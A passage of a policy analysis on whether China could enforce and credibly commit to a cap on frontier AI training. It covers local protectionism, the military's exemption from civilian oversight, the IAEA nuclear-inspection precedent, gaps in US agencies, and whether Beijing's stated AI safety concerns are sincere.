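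Local governments have their own reasons to protect these companies. A successful AI firm brings jobs, tax revenue and prestige, and officials have tended to win promotion when their local economies grow. Anhui province has iFlytek, a leader in speech recognition, and Guizhou has built much of its development plan around data centres. If national inspectors wanted to close an AI firm or data centre, the local government might warn the owner first.

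During China's campaign against air pollution, which began in 2013, some local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, interfered with monitors or put off enforcement to protect their factories. Compliance improved once Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which did not rely on local officials. Beijing could do the same for AI, but that would take time, and several large training runs might finish before it noticed that local reports were false.

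The army is the biggest gap in Beijing's ability to enforce limits on AI. China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law leave military networks and data to rules made by the Central Military Commission, so a civilian regulator would have no right to inspect a military data centre. The army also has teams in cities such as Shenzhen, Xi'an and Chongqing that look for useful commercial technology, and Asia Society found signs that these teams have kept working despite the purges. A military project could therefore use civilian companies' technology while staying outside the civilian rules.

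Any limit on the army's AI would have to go through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and where he has purged nearly every other member. This could make compliance simpler, since he could give the order without negotiating with rival generals. But no one in the army or the government would have the job of objecting if he withdrew it.

### The example of nuclear power

Supporters of an AI agreement can cite China's civilian nuclear industry as proof that foreign inspectors can work in China. Since 1989, an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has let inspectors visit some of China's civilian nuclear sites. In 2002, China became the first nuclear power recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept additional reporting and access rules.

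China's nuclear regulator is part of the environment ministry, so it is not independent. But it has capable staff and clear technical standards, and it has invited foreign experts to review its work. China has built dozens of reactors without a serious accident that outsiders know of. An AI regulator could likewise be useful without being independent of the party, as long as it was competent and foreigners could check some of its results.

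The comparison is less encouraging for a nationwide cap. China lists civilian sites that are open to inspection, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. China can take sites off the list, and its weapons plants were never on it. The United States has a similar arrangement, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets both countries have nuclear weapons. The inspections can show that material at a listed plant stays in peaceful use, but they were never meant to rule out a secret programme somewhere else.

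An AI agreement with the same terms would let Beijing open Alibaba's data centres to inspection and leave out the army's. Inspectors might report for years that every site they visited was under the cap, even if the army's were over it.

A state can also end voluntary disclosures without breaking a treaty. China voluntarily sent the IAEA yearly figures on its civilian plutonium, which other countries could read, but stopped after 2017.

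China also had strong reasons of its own to run its reactors safely. An accident would kill Chinese people and could stop the industry from growing. Beijing has a similar interest in preventing an AI system from escaping human control. But its leaders might see a successful secret training run as more like a new weapon than a faulty reactor, so China's handling of nuclear power is little guide to how they would treat a limit on such runs.

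### Capacity and credibility

Some people confuse capacity with credibility when they discuss China's promises. Capacity is Beijing's ability to make companies and officials obey a cap, while credibility also depends on whether Beijing would still want them to obey.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the leadership will still want to keep the cap, and a 70 percent chance that it can enforce the cap if it wants to. The promise then has a 42 percent chance of holding (0.6 × 0.7). A perfect enforcement system would raise that to only 60 percent. To raise it further, other countries would have to change what the leadership wants, for example with better inspections or heavier penalties.

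More capacity to enforce limits could even make the leadership less likely to keep its word. A government that can order every company to stop can also secretly let one restart, tell local officials to ignore it and punish any employee who talks, which would make the restart harder to detect.

A crackdown on private AI companies would therefore be weak evidence that Beijing was honouring the cap, because an honest government would carry one out, but so would one that planned to move the best engineers and chips into a secret military project. If the Americans saw officials close a large data centre in Guizhou, they would still want to know where the chips went.

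Weak capacity can also make an accidental breach look like a deliberate one. If inspectors found a forbidden training run in Anhui, Beijing might say that the province had hidden it, whether that was true or Beijing had ordered the run itself. A good treaty would make each government responsible for everything on its territory and give it a short deadline to stop any forbidden run and hand over the records. A government that had been deceived by its own officials would have little reason to refuse.

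### American agencies have the same gap

The United States would also have trouble carrying out a cap. Its best government team for testing advanced models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have voluntary agreements that let CAISI evaluate their models, but CAISI can't stop a company from releasing a model.

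Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that created a classified process for judging whether a model has dangerous hacking abilities. It encourages developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release. They can refuse, and the process does not cover how much computing power they use in training.

In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he used to work at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government worked out the new order. Asia Society says senior US officials change with each administration, so a Chinese negotiator may have to start again with new people every four years.

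Still, Washington can act quickly when it already has the legal power. The Commerce Department used export control law this year to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Parts of the government also have expertise. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in top-secret facilities for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

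China could probably stop a company faster than the United States could. An American president would need a new law to impose a general cap on AI training, and companies could lobby against it or sue. Once the law passed, though, the president would find it harder than Xi would to exempt a company in secret.

### Does Beijing mean it?

Beijing's statements about AI safety could reflect real worry, or they could be a way to get American chips and slow a rival down. The difference matters because a leadership that feared losing control of advanced AI would have less reason to break a cap by training a dangerous model in secret.

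MIRI argues that Chinese concern about AI is genuine. It collected Chinese statements on governing AI going back to 2017, five years before the United States imposed broad controls on chip exports. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that humanity must keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who now helps oversee China's technology policy, warned in Davos in 2025 that reckless competition could lead to an obvious disaster that everyone had ignored.

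MIRI, which favours a halt, collected only promising signs. Some of the strongest quotations come from scientists such as Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who has warned of "existential risks", and Zeng Yi, who has spoken about human extinction. These scientists may influence the leadership, but Asia Society points out that none of them has formal authority to negotiate.

Documents written for Chinese developers are better evidence of Beijing's concern about AI risks than speeches to foreigners, which may be meant to help China bargain for chips. China's national cybersecurity standards committee helped to issue a revised AI safety framework in September 2025. It covers loss of control and the use of AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it grades risks by severity. Chinese researchers are also paying more attention to AI safety. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal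 With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026.

Yet only five of China's ten leading developers reported any safety tests with a new model over the past year, according to the same group. Given what it did to Ant and Manus, Beijing could have required all ten to do so if it had been really frightened. AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that safety came second to development and economic growth.

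McGuire, the former White House official, is more cynical, pointing to the Chinese complaints about export controls at the Geneva talks. MIRI also did not quote the part of Xi's Shanghai speech, noted by Thorbecke, in which Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which is how Beijing describes American limits on chip sales.

The format of the new talks makes it easier to trade safety for chips. Chinese and American officials discussed AI during their trade negotiations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent, who leads the trade negotiations, also has a major role in the AI talks. Thorbecke argues that the two subjects should be kept apart. They were still linked in Shenzhen, where the leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness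 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

But if Beijing mainly wanted chips, it should be buying the ones it can get. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. Beijing may be holding out for better chips. It may also have decided that American chips are not worth the risk of another ban, in which case offering them would do less to persuade China to limit AI than many people in Washington assume.

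Slowing down the United States cannot be the whole explanation either. At the White House in September, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump wanted to keep the technology "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump was unlikely to take Xi up on a binding limit, so Xi could expect such remarks to make China look responsible at little risk, whether or not he believed them.

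Beijing is suspicious too. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, cited by Thorbecke, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. Chinese officials who believe this might reject inspections even if they worried about the same dangers as the Americans.

Both readings could be true, since a government can fear uncontrolled AI and also want its rival to slow down. Washington could learn more by proposing a measure that would place a small burden on both countries and is unrelated to chip sales. For example, each could require its ten largest developers to publish safety tests before releasing a model. China could impose such a rule within months, so if it refused or kept delaying, it could not credibly blame a lack of capacity.
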